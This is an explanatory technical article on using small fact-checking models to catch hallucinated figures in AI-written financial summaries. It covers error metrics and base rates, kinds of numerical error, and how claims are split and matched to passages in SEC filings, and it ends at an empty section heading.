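# Detecting hallucinated numbers in financial text with small fact-checking models

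## What a number checker does and how its mistakes are counted

Language models now summarise company filings and answer questions about them, and some of the figures they write are wrong. A model might summarise an annual report and give revenue as $4.8 billion when the report shows $4.2 billion. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives this mismatch as an example of the alerts that analysts valued most in a four-week trial of its checking system. The $4.8 billion is a hallucinated number, which is a figure in model-written text that the evidence given to the model does not support.

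A verifier is a model or program that decides whether evidence supports a claim. If it decides the evidence doesn't, it flags the claim, which is then held back for correction or review. Small verifiers have roughly 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer, and can run on one graphics card. They sometimes pass wrong figures and sometimes flag correct ones, and a published score is easy to misread without knowing how each kind of mistake was counted.

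### Supported, unsupported and true

A verifier checks numerical claims. Each is a single checkable statement that contains or implies a quantity, such as "gross margin was 45.2% in the fourth quarter of 2023". The evidence is the passage, table or filed data that the verifier compares with the claim. A claim is supported if the evidence establishes it. It is unsupported if the evidence contradicts it, as with the $4.8 billion, or leaves the matter open, for instance because the table covers a full year and the claim concerns one quarter. Guo and colleagues label these two failures "contradicted" and "unverifiable" and count both in the hallucination rate. The format of the number does not matter. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle tables in annual reports, treats "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as the same value.

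A claim can be supported by the evidence without being true, and the reverse is also possible. If a filing contains an error, a faithful summary repeats it and the verifier passes the summary. A model may also add something true that the evidence lacks. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which tested models on open-ended data analysis, measured the share of their findings that were factual but could not be derived from the data supplied. On company annual reports, the share was 5.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9% for GPT-5 Mini. Often the model had explained a change in a company's finances by a real event, such as an acquisition, that the input did not support.

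Whether such additions are errors depends on the task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that summaries are usually judged against the source document, while answers to general questions are judged against real-world facts, whether or not a document is supplied. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 model answers to general questions by hand for factual correctness and compared automatic judges with those labels. Judges told to look for support in a short reference answer tended to mark correct extra detail as hallucinated. For most pairings of judge and answering model, telling the judge to assess factual correctness instead brought its verdicts closer to the human labels. Valjakka and colleagues do not criticise support checks for summaries and other work from supplied documents, where support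 is often the intended test. Support seems the right test for filings too, since an analyst who cannot trace a figure to the filing has no easy way of knowing whether it is true.

### Filings as evidence

The evidence is often a Form 10-K, the annual report that most US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains that a 10-K includes audited financial statements and management's discussion of the results. Companies file the shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the accuracy of both forms, but the SEC "does not vouch for the accuracy" of either. So a verifier that passes "revenue was $4.2 billion" has established only that the filing shows that figure.

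Companies also file many of these figures in XBRL, a machine-readable format that attaches a tag to each value. In the current version, people and programs can read the same document, and each tagged value comes with a definition and a reporting period, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL* page. A program can therefore look up revenue for a given year without interpreting the layout of a table. For US companies' annual and quarterly reports, the tagging rules apply to the cover page, the financial statements with their footnotes and schedules, and some special disclosures. They don't apply to management's discussion, so a verifier still has to work from prose for figures that appear only there.

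### What goes in, what comes out, and why small

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes the basic design in an early small verifier for general text. The verifier takes a document and a claim and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. It bases that answer on a support score, which is its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the claim is supported. In *FISCAL* (2025), Sharma, Saberi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier for numerical financial claims that answers "yes" or "no", and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

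The verifier flags every claim that scores below a chosen threshold. A claim with a score of 0.62 passes at a threshold of 0.5, the default in *MiniCheck*, but not at 0.7. Raising the threshold can only add flags, some on errors and some on good claims, so the best setting depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false flag.

Large models can also do this job, often more accurately, but small ones are cheaper and faster, which matters when a text needs many checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Running its 770-million-parameter verifier on about 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Guo and colleagues report that their full system cost $0.003 per query with an 8-billion-parameter verifier and $0.047 with GPT-4o. The small model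 took 0.34 seconds per claim, and GPT-4o took 6.1 seconds. Both comparisons use large models from 2024 or earlier and prices from that time, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

The other reason is confidentiality. Sharma and colleagues expect small open models to fit compliance-sensitive settings more easily than closed commercial services. A bank that runs the verifier on its own hardware does not have to send client documents or unpublished drafts to an outside company.

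### Four outcomes on 1,000 claims

In a made-up example, a verifier checks 1,000 numerical claims, of which 100 are unsupported. The base rate, the share of claims that are unsupported, is 10%. Each claim falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 80 caught errors | 20 misses | 100 |
| Supported claims | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 900 |
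| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A miss is an unsupported claim that the verifier passes, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it flags. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported: 80 / 125 = 64%.
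- The false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that the verifier flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 93.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 71.1%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that the verifier wrongly flags, while precision depends on the share of all flags that are false alarms. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, 36% of the flags in this example are false alarms, because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones nine to one.

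Accuracy can make a verifier look better than it is when errors are rare. If 10% of claims are wrong, a program that passed every claim would score 90% but catch no errors. Recall can also mislead, because a program that flagged every claim would score 100%. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a model that came close to doing this. It tested models as hallucination detectors on 808 Korean financial dialogues, half of which contained a hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 95.8%, but its precision was 52.0%, barely above the 50% it would have had by flagging everything. These figures imply that it flagged about 92% of the dialogues.

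F1 guards against both tricks because the harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. F1 also equals twice the caught errors divided by the sum of twice the caught errors, the misses and the false alarms, which here is 160 / 225. This formula shows two limits of F1. It ignores the 855 correct passes, and it gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, though few firms would consider the two equally serious.

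### Which class is "positive"

The general vocabulary of classification speaks of true and false positives and negatives, and leaves it to the user to say which class is the positive one. In error detection the natural choice is "unsupported", the thing one is looking for. A miss is then a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. But a researcher who thinks of the task as confirming claims may choose "supported", and the two kinds of mistake trade names. These are the same 1,000 verdicts under each choice:

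| | "Unsupported" is positive | "Supported" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 caught errors | 855 correct passes |
| False positives | 45 false alarms | 20 misses |
| False negatives | 20 misses | 45 false alarms |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | 64% | 97.7% |
| F1 | 71.1% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The verifier is the same in every column. A seller could truthfully advertise a "recall of 95%" for a product that misses one error in five.

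Researchers use both conventions. Guo and colleagues count hallucinated claims as positive. Sharma and colleagues code a supported claim as 1, and they credit their training with higher recall and fewer false negatives. On the usual reading of that coding, false negatives are supported claims that the model rejected, so the model raises fewer false alarms, but this does not by itself show that it misses fewer errors. *VeriFin* (2026), a system that combines language models with formal rules to check financial claims, has a published precision of 100% on the claims it accepts. *MiniCheck* mixes the two conventions. It codes supported claims as 1 but calls for a low false positive rate because most generated statements are correct, which makes sense only if a "positive" is an error.

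*MiniCheck* avoids the problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed. In the example, this is (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5% under either convention. However, a verifier that flagged 95% of unsupported claims and passed 80% of supported ones would get the same score, though it would be very different to work with. It is therefore best to ask for the four counts when comparing verifiers. From here on, "recall" means the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags.

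### Why precision falls when errors are rare

The next example uses the same verifier, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and changes only how many of the 1,000 claims are unsupported.

| Base rate | Caught errors | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 25 | 475 | 80% | 94.1% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
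| 10% | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 64.0% | 71.1% | 93.5% |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 931 | 80% | 24.6% | 37.6% | 94.7% |

At a base rate of 50%, typical of a balanced test set, nearly every flag is right. At 2%, a reviewer reads 65 flagged claims to find 16 errors. Recall stays put because it looks only at the unsupported claims, however few there are. Precision mixes the two groups, so it moves with their sizes. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

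precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A pass becomes more reliable from row to row. Of the claims that pass, 17% are unsupported in the first row, 2.3% in the second and 0.4% in the third.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on market data, where they could check every detection. Their detector treated sudden moves in US stock-index futures as a sign that an official economic announcement had come out. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates. Its precision was 100% when announcements made up all the candidates, 91% when they made up 82%, and 18% when they made up about 10%. Averaging the first two precisions to predict the third would have given 95.5%, while the formula gave 17.7%.

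*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) gives a realistic range of base rates for financial text, based on 77,272 claims in memos by four AI agents. The checks refuted 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims and left another 5% to 11% unverified. The base rate is therefore under 2% if only contradictions count, and roughly 7% to 12% if unverified claims also count, as the definition of "unsupported" requires. Wrong numbers made up 61% of the refutations for Codex, 79% for Claude and 88% for DeepSeek. Errors are more common in harder calculations. Zhang and colleagues found error rates of 10% to 20% on multi-step calculations, even among the leading models of mid-2025.

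A better writing model lowers the base rate of wrong claims, which can reduce the share of a verifier's rejections that are correct, even when the verifier is good. On one 600-item test in *VeriFin*, the system let no wrong claim through, whichever model had written the claims. When the writer was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was usually wrong, the published counts imply that 482 of the system's 555 rejections were correct. When it was GPT-5.5, only 3 of 40 were. This share fell because GPT-5.5 made almost no errors, even though the false-alarm rate also fell, from 68% to 6% of the correct claims on which the system gave a verdict.

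A verifier's recall varies less than its precision, but it still depends on which errors turn up. The detector that Huang and colleagues studied caught 90% of the announcements in the first set of dates but only about two thirds in the other two. Guo and colleagues report a recall of 90.2% overall, but 71.4% on a set of 50 claims whose false values were within 5% of the true ones. The $4.8 billion in the opening example is 14% too high. If the model had written $4.3 billion, the error would have been within 5% and probably harder to catch.

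## Deciding which numerical errors to look for

Size is only one factor that makes an error hard to catch. A figure can match the filing digit for digit and still be wrong if the text states or implies the wrong measure, entity, period or unit. Anyone who builds or buys a verifier has to decide which of these mistakes it should look for, since that determines what its training data and tests should include.

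The table gives an example of each main kind of error. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) found the errors about named companies in answers by current models. The last example comes from a small model that Li and Liu (2026) trained on financial text for *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. Guo and colleagues give the other three as illustrations.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
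| Wrong value | Revenue given as $42.3 billion when the table shows $38.7 billion |
| Wrong period | $7,832 million of Microsoft debt, from a first-quarter report, given as the figure for the end of fiscal 2026, which was $9,227 million |
| Wrong unit or scale | $542 in a JPMorgan pay table given as $0.54 million |
| Wrong entity | 256 shares held by one Point72 firm given as the holding of the whole Point72 group, which was 2,854,645 |
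| Wrong line item | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year, $4,892 million, given as all its debt due within a year, which was $4,955 million |
| Wrong comparison | Revenue growth given as 15% when it was 8% |
| Wrong derived ratio | Gross margin given as 62.4% when it was 58.1% |
| Implied quantity with no basis | "Maintained stable net debt levels", in a summary of a passage that does not mention debt |

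These kinds of error overlap. If a model calculates growth using revenue from the wrong year, it makes both a wrong-period error and a wrong comparison. Two researchers can therefore report very different results for similar mistakes if one labels the incorrect final claim and the other labels the first incorrect step.

### Looked-up, compared and calculated figures

Guo and colleagues split 1,200 answers to questions about filings into 4,847 claims and had three financial experts label which claims the evidence supported. They then sorted the claims into six types and published hallucination rates for four of them. The figures in the last column come from multiplying out their percentages.

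| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Hallucination rate | Implied number of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational (a derived figure, such as a margin) | 13.8% | 28.4% | 190 |
| Comparative (across periods or companies) | 16.8% | 22.1% | 180 |
| Numerical (a specific figure) | 31.2% | 19.7% | 298 |
| Regulatory (a reference to a rule) | 5.2% | 8.3% | 21 |

The other two types are temporal claims, such as "revenue declined in Q3 2024", and entity-attribute claims, such as "the CFO is Jane Smith". Derived figures were the most likely to be wrong, but plain figures produced the most errors because there were more than twice as many of them. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote all the answers. Both are old, so a current model would probably have lower error rates, though the ranking of the claim types may have changed less.

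This work also offers some guidance on how many error types to use. When Guo and colleagues used three types instead of six, their verifier's F1 fell from 91.4% to 87.1%. Ten types gave 91.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. With twelve types, human labellers agreed too little, and their kappa fell below 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of calculation more directly. They hid figures in the management's discussion sections of annual reports and asked models to restore them from the tables and nearby text. Their main set contains 2,406 figures from 453 large US companies. The table shows the share of figures each model restored correctly and the number of figures in each group.

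| Model | Read from one cell (1,606) | One measure compared (635) | Two measures combined (135) | Several steps (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 49.9% | 43.7% | 10.0% |

The last column covers only ten figures, so the 10% to 20% error rate quoted earlier amounts to one or two mistakes. The main set may also leave out the hardest cases, because Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if three leading models all rated the context as sufficient to recover it.

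In a smaller set of 300 figures, which financial experts sorted by hand, error rates rose more clearly with the difficulty of the calculation. The percentages for Claude Sonnet 4 work out at 8 errors on 212 lookups, 4 on 58 comparisons, 4 on 22 two-measure calculations and 5 on 8 multi-step ones. Lookups still accounted for 8 of the 21 errors, so a verifier that concentrated on ratios and growth rates would have missed more than a third of this model's mistakes.

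Scale errors can matter a lot with weaker models. Llama-3.3-70B often found the right digits but omitted the scale, writing, for example, "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Comparisons become riskier when the figures come from different documents. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on 7,500 questions about SEC filings. Compared with questions about a single document, accuracy fell by 18.60% on questions about one company's filings over several years and by 14.35% on comparisons between companies. The models invented comparisons more often and mixed up periods and companies. Many of the questions concern text as well as numbers, so these drops don't measure numerical errors alone, but they suggest that a test set should include claims that span several filings.

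### The first cause of a wrong answer

Arithmetic plays a much smaller role when errors are counted by cause. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a public dataset of 357 answers by financial agents, which are models that look up data and calculate over several steps. The dataset marks 190 answers as wrong, and the researchers assigned each of these a single cause.

| Cause | Wrong answers | Share |
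|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that do not belong together (different company, unit, measure or basis) | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Error in arithmetic, sign or an accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

An accounting identity is a relation that must hold between figures, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. In one sign error, involving Citibank's pension expense, the agent correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but then reported an increase of $6 million.

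Much of the contrast with Guo and colleagues comes from what each group counted. Guo and colleagues report how often each type of claim is wrong, whatever the reason, while Guan and colleagues report why whole answers were wrong and label only the earliest cause. In one case an agent took Walmart's income from the wrong table and reported that foreign income fell 8.9%, when it actually rose 65.6%. This is a comparative claim under Guo and colleagues' scheme, but under Guan and colleagues' it is most naturally an evidence error, because the agent had the wrong figures before it compared anything. Agents fetch data before they calculate, so labelling only the earliest cause favours evidence errors, and an answer with both faults is counted only as an evidence error. These agents also had to find their own data, which gave them many chances to fetch the wrong data.

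The 76.3% figure is less reliable than the claim-type rates, which are based on experts' labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned each cause in a single call, and no person validated the results. The categories are also hard to distinguish. For example, one agent compared Walmart's ratio for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024, which could be classed as using the wrong period or as combining figures that do not belong together. A few borderline cases would not change the ranking of causes, but a model that tended to choose the broad evidence category could have inflated that category's share considerably.

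Even so, the study gives a good reason not to rely on rechecking a model's arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues describe a fund that bought 90% of a venture, which bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the fund's investment as $55.9 million, which is 90% of the price. The multiplication is right, but a mortgage had paid for much of the purchase, and the fund had invested only $20.2 million. To catch such an error, a verifier has to check the inputs and the method against the evidence, as well as check the arithmetic.

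### Right number, wrong account

Zhu and colleagues studied a kind of evidence error they call "right number, wrong account", which a simple search of the filing cannot catch. They asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. The answer is in Form 13F, on which investment managers report their shareholdings. The model answered 256, which appears in a filing but covers only one firm in the group.

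To measure it, they gave each claim three separate verdicts:

- Value: the digits match the number in the cited source, or the arithmetic follows from the inputs.
- Binding: the number refers to the entity, line item, period, unit and scope that the claim states.
- Support: the cited source is authoritative and current, and backs both the number and its meaning.

A claim has a right-number, wrong-account error if it passes the value check but fails the binding check. This includes scale errors, because the value check ignores factors of a thousand. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested three current models on 540 questions, with 2,163 SEC documents to search. The table shows the share of scored claims with this error.

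| Subject of the questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Managers' shareholdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| All questions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

The first row is the best guide for someone who checks summaries of annual reports, but it counts only one kind of error. The share of financial-statement claims that failed on support, the category closest to "unsupported" as used here, was 3.8% for Claude, 2.5% for GPT and 18.5% for DeepSeek. These figures are not a fair ranking of the models, because the models declined different numbers of questions and the scoring program could not assess 36.8% of Claude's claims.

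The high rates for shareholdings come largely from questions about group totals. These made up 11% of the questions but produced 44% of the errors, and in half of those errors the model gave one firm's holding as the total. Only nine groups were involved, so the rate is uncertain. The search tool also often missed text the models needed. In a separate test with standard queries, it found all the necessary text for 57% of questions overall but only 10% of those about a manager's largest holdings.

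Across all the questions, 64% of the right-number, wrong-account errors concerned the line item or concept, 13% the period and 12% the entity or scope. The first category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs or with the wrong formula, and 179 of the 394 errors were calculations whose result differed from the reference answer. This agrees with Guan and colleagues' finding that agents rarely get the arithmetic wrong.

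Plain copying errors were even rarer. A financial analyst checked 360 of the claims against the filings. The scoring program had marked the value wrong in 31 of these, but the analyst judged 26 of the 31 to be correct. When weighted to represent all scored claims, the analyst's verdicts imply that 99.7% had the right value and 88.0% had the right binding. A verifier that looks only for changed digits would therefore miss most of the errors current models make.

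A figure can be correct even though it comes from the wrong document. One model answered a question about Apple's 2022 pay disclosures with a 50% limit taken from the 2024 disclosures. The limit was the same in both years, so the claim would pass a check against the correct answer. A reviewer who opened the cited document would find nothing about 2022 in it. Firms that require a traceable source should count this as an error, while others may choose to accept it.

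Counts of error types are reliable only if the labelling is accurate. An early version of Zhu and colleagues' scoring program failed 29.2% of Claude's claims on binding. After they reviewed a sample by hand and fixed the 18 kinds of fault they found in the program, the failure rate on the same answers fell to 6.2%.

### Figures with no basis in the source

In all these cases the model started with a real number. Li and Liu, in a study published in September 2026, looked at summaries containing figures that correspond to nothing in the source. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, by training it further on specialised examples. Each version then summarised the same 240 passages, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from 10-K filings. Only half of the passages contained absolute amounts.

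Li and Liu sort fabrications by how hard they are to detect:

- Overt: an amount with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion".
- Covert-explicit: a magnitude without a currency marker, such as "3.3 billion".
- Covert-implicit: a claim that implies a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Percentages with no basis in the source also belong here.

The table shows the share of summaries in which an automatic detector found each level.

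| Version of the model | Extra training examples | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial language | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Financial language, larger set | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Financial language, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for overt fabrication in the last version, but the results section gives 90.8%, which matches the published count of 218 out of 240 summaries. The original model did better than its row in the table suggests, because most of the errors flagged in its output were false alarms. In those cases, it had copied a dollar amount correctly or repeated a phrase such as "remained stable" from the source.

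The fine-tuned versions had apparently memorised what a financial summary looks like and filled in the usual figures. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the first fine-tuned version, and "USD 1011 million" in 50% of those by the last. One source passage gave a 142% rise in Nvidia's data center revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%, but both of these fine-tuned versions reported revenue of $1.3 billion, with growth of 13% in one case and 11% in the other. Such repetition is easy to look for, and Li and Liu suggest investigating any specific figure that appears in more than 10% of a model's outputs regardless of the input.

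The 3,500 examples of financial language serve as a control for the amount of training. They led to less overt fabrication than 1,000 such examples, while a mixed set of 3,500 led to more, so Li and Liu conclude that the calculation examples made the problem worse. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. On synthetic passages, the control version repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented figures. Its 64.6% fabrication rate is therefore probably too low, and the 26.2-point gap between it and the mixed version too large. The mixed set also added general financial questions, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the calculations. And on passages without amounts, the mixed version fabricated slightly less than the first fine-tuned version (90.0% against 96.7%).

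The jump from 5.4% to over 80% is far too large for these problems to explain. It comes from one small model and one training recipe, so the rate may not hold for other financial models. Still, it shows that a firm that fine-tunes its own summariser should test whether the model invents amounts, especially when the source passage contains no amounts.

Li and Liu also checked their detector against two human annotators on the summaries of 50 passages. The detector uses text patterns and searches the source for matching values or words, so it is much simpler than a trained verifier. Its recall was 98.9% on overt fabrications (87 of 88), 53.4% on covert-explicit ones (39 of 73) and 54.3% on covert-implicit ones (19 of 35). These counts exclude cases where the annotators disagreed.

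The middle figure may exaggerate the difficulty. Nearly all of those misses were on passages without amounts, where the annotators had marked phrases such as "3.3 billion". The annotators often disagreed about whether to count such a phrase separately when it is part of a currency amount, so the detector may already have caught some of these fabrications as overt ones. Implicit claims are hard for people too, with an annotator kappa of 0.45, compared with 0.88 for overt fabrications. A team that wants to catch words like "stable" therefore needs a written rule for when they count as unsupported.

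### A checklist of error types

This list can be used to label claims, choose training examples or judge a vendor's test set. It starts with errors of meaning, the most common kind in current models. A labeller should mark every type that applies and note separately which error came first, so that the results can be counted by claim or by cause.

| Error type | The claim is unsupported if |
|---|---|
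| Line item | The number measures something else, such as long-term debt instead of all debt |
| Period | The number belongs to another year, quarter or date |
| Entity or scope | The number belongs to another company, or to one part of the group that the claim describes |
| Unit or scale | The currency, the per-share basis or the thousands, millions or billions are wrong. The unit may not appear beside the number: Form 13F values changed from thousands of dollars to dollars on January 3, 2023 |
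| Value | The digits differ by more than rounding allows. "$4.2 billion" fits values from about $4.15 billion to $4.25 billion |
| Comparison | The size or direction of the change is wrong, or the two figures differ in period, company or definition |
| Derived figure | An input, the formula or the arithmetic is wrong |
| Implied quantity | Nothing in the evidence backs a word such as "stable" or "majority". One agent called 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations the majority |
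| Invented figure | The evidence contains neither the number nor the inputs needed to calculate it |
| Outdated source | A later document has replaced the evidence. One model gave a Coca-Cola pay-plan limit as 100% from an old plan document, when the filing for the year in question gave 95% |

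## Splitting the text into claims and finding the evidence

Before a verifier can look for these errors, a program has to split the text into claims and find the evidence for each one. A mistake at either step can lead to a wrong verdict even if the verifier works well.

### One sentence, three claims

A summary of results from Acme, a made-up company, might contain this sentence: "In the third quarter of 2024, revenue rose 9% to $4.2 billion and gross margin was 45.2%." An atomic claim states one thing, so this sentence splits into three atomic claims, one for each figure.

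| Claim | Value | Unit | Entity | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's revenue was $4.2 billion in Q3 2024 | 4.2 | Billions of US dollars | Acme | Q3 2024 |
| Acme's revenue was 9% higher in Q3 2024 than in Q3 2023 | 9 | Percent change | Acme | Q3 2024 against Q3 2023 |
| Acme's gross margin was 45.2% in Q3 2024 | 45.2 | Percent of revenue | Acme | Q3 2024 |

The sentence doesn't name Acme, so the program has to take the name from the surrounding text. It also doesn't specify which quarter the 9% rise is measured from. Companies usually compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, but the writer could have meant the second quarter of 2024, and the verdict may depend on which quarter is used.

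Guo and colleagues' system records these four fields for each plain figure, and for a calculated figure it also identifies the implied formula. The line item, such as revenue or gross margin, appears only in the wording of the claim. It should probably have its own field, since most of the right-number, wrong-account errors Zhu and colleagues found concerned the line item or concept.

### What splitting can lose

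If the program drops the reporting period, the first claim becomes "Acme's revenue was $4.2 billion". Even if the original claim was correct, the search may return the full-year figure of $16.1 billion, and the verifier then raises a false alarm. If third-quarter revenue was $3.9 billion and fourth-quarter revenue was $4.2 billion, the shortened claim matches the fourth-quarter figure and the verifier misses the error. Dropping the entity can cause the same errors when a filing gives figures for both a group and its subsidiaries. Guo and colleagues attribute 19% of their verifier's misses to periods that the text implied but did not state.

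*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares ways of splitting the statement that France had 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One existing method drops the date and the exclusion, leaving only the claim that France has 64.5 million people. Another keeps the whole statement as one claim, so a verdict of "unsupported" does not show which part is wrong. *TriQua* keeps the population figure as the core claim and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, and its verifier marks the part that fails. For a reviewer of financial text, learning that a figure is right but the quarter is wrong is more useful than learning only that the claim is unsupported.

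Splitting can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with their evidence. With a 397-billion-parameter model, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for their method and 81.1% for the one that produces bare claims. With a 122-billion-parameter model, checking claims whole scored 87.6% and their method scored 83.5%. Splitting led to more rejections of supported claims because a whole claim was rejected if any part of it was. A sentence with a single figure may therefore be better left intact.

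Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured how often lost context changes the verdict on a claim. They extracted claims from general answers by Microsoft Copilot and checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and search engine. Some of these changes may come from different search results, since each version had its own search.

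Splitting can also remove figures altogether. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a poor splitter might reduce the American flag's 50 stars and 13 stripes to "numerous stars and stripes". Claims extracted by the four methods they tested covered between 56.1% and 92.2% of the verifiable details. Their own method also skips any sentence whose meaning it cannot determine from the context. That is sensible for general fact-checking, but a number checker that skips a sentence without flagging it will miss any error in it. A simple safeguard is to compare the numbers in the original text with those in the claims and send any missing from the claims to a person.

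### Searching the filing

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. Embedding search converts the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's. It can match "sales" with "revenue", but it may not reliably distinguish two table rows that differ only in their year.

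Many systems combine the two. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) describes a program that checks companies' claims against SEC filings. It cuts the filings into passages of about 700 characters and gives each passage this score:

score = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

A passage ranked second in both searches scores 0.0323, slightly more than the 0.0320 for a passage ranked first in one and fourth in the other, so the formula favours passages that rank well in both. The program keeps the six highest-scoring passages.

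Filings from different years repeat much of the same language, and Jiang and colleagues found that searches persistently returned material from the wrong company or year. Filtering before the search helps prevent this. The system in *FinVeriQA* (2026) restricts each search to one company, its latest filing and the relevant section. A verifier should instead use the claim's period to choose the filing, which is another reason to record the period. Finding the section can also fail, because each heading in a 10-K appears in both the table of contents and the body. An early version of the system returned 40 characters of Nvidia's risk section instead of 114,916.

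### Keeping headers with their figures

Search programs usually cut documents into pieces, called chunks, and this can separate a figure from the header that gives its unit or year. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) measured the problem in a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. The report gives some amounts in lakh (100,000) and others in crore (10 million), and the header with the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. The table shows what share of the chunks containing figures had no unit or no year.

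| Chunk size in characters | Ordinary chunks: no unit | Ordinary chunks: no year | Headers copied in: no unit | Headers copied in: no year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67.4% | 73.8% | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| 2,000 | 18.0% | 45.9% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 5.4% | 40.5% | 0.4% | 27.2% |

Copying the nearest headers into each chunk almost solved the unit problem, but more than a quarter of the chunks still had no year because some tables run for many pages under a single year header. Missing years are probably less of a problem in company filings, which have shorter tables. They are not a problem for figures tagged in XBRL, which records the period for each value.

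Another approach attaches the full path of row and column headers to every value, so a cell might read "Revenue, three months ended September 30, 2024, in millions: 4,200". In *Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure* (2026), human raters gave this method 4.14 out of 5 on tables with several levels of headers, and gave 3.35 to putting each table in a single chunk. The two methods did equally well on simple tables. In *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Guttal, Magotra and colleagues (2026) kept each row together with its column names. With keyword search, the share of queries that returned the right chunk first rose from 36.6% to 75.4%.

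Keyword search does well on documents full of tables. On 51 questions about the Gujarat report, embedding search at its best setting led to correct answers for 35.3%. An agent that searched for words and then read the surrounding lines got 58.8% right, and ordinary keyword search did not differ significantly from the agent. But a keyword search for "48964.89" will not find "48,964.89", so the program should first remove commas from both the claim and the document.

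### Matching claims to passages

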